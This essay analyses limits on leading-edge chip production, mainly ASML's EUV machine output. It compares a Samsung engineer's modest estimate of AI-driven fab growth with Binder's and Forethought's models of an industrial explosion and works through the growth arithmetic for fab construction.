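ASML can make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 85 and then 110 machines a year. If a leading-edge fab needs 10–20 machines, 65 would equip three to six fabs a year and 110 would equip five to eleven.

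By October this was no longer enough. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that customers keep raising their forecasts and that some have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML is now looking for ways to expand by more than 30% in 2028.

The capacity increases ASML planned in July needed no new cleanrooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of ASML's call with investors. Larger increases might need them. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

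Chipmakers can also get more wafers out of their machines by upgrading them. Service and upgrades made up €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion sales in the third quarter of 2026, and demand for upgrades that raise productivity was stronger than the company had expected.

Growth of 30% a year is fast for something as complicated as an EUV machine, but the AI computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If chip designs stopped improving and AI chips could take no more wafers from other products, the supply of EUV machines would limit AI's growth long before money did. A working replacement for EUV would remove this limit and cut costs.

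### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States has estimated how much faster leading-edge chip capacity (7 nm and below) would grow if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. The trade association SEMI expects this capacity to grow 14% a year. With such an AI, the engineer thinks it would grow 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two to three years. At those rates, the world would have only 8–11% more capacity after three years than without the AI.

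The argument is that a lack of intelligence isn't what holds fabs back. An AI could plan, train technicians and analyse defects much faster than people do, and might save three to six months of construction. It couldn't make concrete cure faster, shorten the weeks a tool must run before its faults show, or learn how a process fails without putting real wafers through it. Above all, it couldn't quickly increase ASML's output of EUV machines, because ASML's suppliers need time to expand.

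The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little. Leading-edge fabs already automate everything except maintenance and repair, and a company can train an entry-level technician in 8–10 weeks.

The engineer calls the 20–30% increase in the growth rate a guess, but a simple calculation supports it. If AI let every new fab open six months early, capacity at any moment would match what it would otherwise have been half a year later, which is about 7% higher (1.14^0.5 ≈ 1.07). Spread over three years, that gain would raise average annual growth from 14% to 16.5%. Opening fabs nine months early would raise it to 17.8%.

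In the same calculation, growth returns to 14% once every fab opens six months early, so the estimate is a poor guide to the longer run. Growth stays higher only if companies start more fabs each year, which depends mostly on the supply of tools.

The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in another. ASML's own forecast confirms the yearly figure. At 65 a quarter, ASML would already make 260 a year, far more than the industry has been able to get. The mistake doesn't undermine the engineer's argument, because the correct figure means EUV machines are scarcer.

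The assumption that ASML can't expand quickly is more doubtful. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would take growth of about 75% a year. At 30% a year, ASML would pass 200 in 2031 without that help. The planned 30% is already twice the capacity growth that the estimate starts from. But wafer output will grow more slowly than the number of machines, because newer nodes need more EUV exposures per wafer.

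The estimate may also understate how much more existing fabs could produce. According to Jones's figures from 2015, the better fabs made just over 70% of the good wafers their tools could have made. If AI scheduling and maintenance raised that from 70% to 85%, output would rise by a fifth with no new buildings or EUV machines. Spread over three years, this alone would raise growth from 14% to about 22% a year. 85% may be out of reach because a fab can't keep every tool busy without long queues, but even half that gain would match the engineer's whole estimate.

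The case against robots covers only the work inside a fab and on its building site. It leaves out the factories that make tools, the suppliers that make parts for those factories, and the mines and power stations that supply them. If robots multiplied there too, the supply of tools would not stay fixed.

### The case for an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of the whole physical economy once machines can do every job in it, including making more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast that growth could be.

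He starts from input–output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest possible growth of an economy that makes all its own inputs. As a one-product example with invented numbers, suppose $1 billion worth of automated factories produces $1.2 billion of machines and buildings a year, after paying for materials and power, and $0.2 billion of that replaces what has worn out. The other $1 billion is a second set of factories, so the economy doubles in a year.

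The real tables give about the same answer. With 2017 production methods and robots in place of workers, output would double roughly every year. When Binder allows for construction time, it would double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would change that if they were cheap enough. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

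*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the return on investment in robots. It argues that the robot population could double within months even if its growth were funded only by the robots' own earnings, and that outside investors would speed it up further. Companies and armies would also have strong reasons to build factories faster than anyone does now.

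The start would be slower because few robots exist yet and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

In this model, growth speeds up during the transition and then settles at a constant, very high rate. It ends up exponential rather than hyperexponential because Binder assumes no new technology. He thinks this assumption would fail within a few doublings, as AI researchers came to outnumber human ones. Growth could then keep accelerating, in line with Forethought's view of the chip production loop.

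Binder finds that robots and their chips would make up such a small share of output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow growth. This result does not depend on cheaper fabs, so it is strong evidence against the claim that fab costs must fall first, provided the tables describe chipmaking well enough.

The tables may miss bottlenecks in specialized equipment because they add up purchases in dollars. A dollar of one industry's machinery counts the same whether it is a simple press or a precise optical tool that only one company can make. An economy could double its machinery output in a year and still have to wait for EUV mirrors. The tables also date from 2017, before chipmakers used EUV machines in volume production.

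Binder argues that workers freed by automation could relieve bottlenecks of this kind. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That works for tasks that people can learn quickly. Polishing mirrors for an EUV machine is probably not one of them, so the first years of the boom could be harder than his average suggests.

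### Which delays could AI shorten?

The engineer and Binder disagree less about today's delays than about which of them would last.

| Delay | Samsung engineer | Binder | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructing fabs | AI saves three to six months | Stays as it is, but output still doubles in under two years | Takes years now, less as AI improves |
| Supply of EUV machines | Hard to speed up | Grows with the rest of the economy | AI takes over ASML's research, and robots build the machines |
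| Raising yield | Always needs real wafers, each taking months | Copying existing processes is enough for growth | Making a chip might eventually take a day |
| Shortage of workers | Training solves it | Main brake on growth today, which robots remove | Robots remove it |
| Regulation | Not counted | Slows growth but can't stop it everywhere | Left out of the estimates |

Their forecasts are close for the first few years. Electricity generation that doubles in four years grows 19% a year, only slightly faster than the engineer's 17–18% for leading-edge chips. After that, the forecasts would diverge because robots would be making the tools and parts that the engineer treats as scarce.

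Forethought bases its idea of making a chip in a day on a comparison with fruit flies, whose population, and therefore total number of brains, can double in days. It acknowledges that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary programs. The example shows that physics allows matter to organise itself into computing devices very fast, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a fab that does this.

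A long construction time doesn't by itself put a ceiling on growth, since a company can start the next fab before it finishes the last one. It does raise the amount that has to be under construction at once. If fabs take L years to build and capacity grows by a factor G each year, then

capacity under construction / existing capacity = G^L − 1

If fabs take three years to build (L = 3) and the industry grows 14% a year, it needs about half as much capacity under construction as it already has (1.14³ − 1 ≈ 0.48). To double every year, it would need seven times its existing capacity under construction (2³ − 1 = 7), and would have to pay for most of that before the new fabs earned anything. If fabs took only one year to build, doubling every year would require only as much capacity under construction as already existed. For an industry growing that fast, cutting the build time from three years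 to one would therefore save more money up front than halving the price of a fab.
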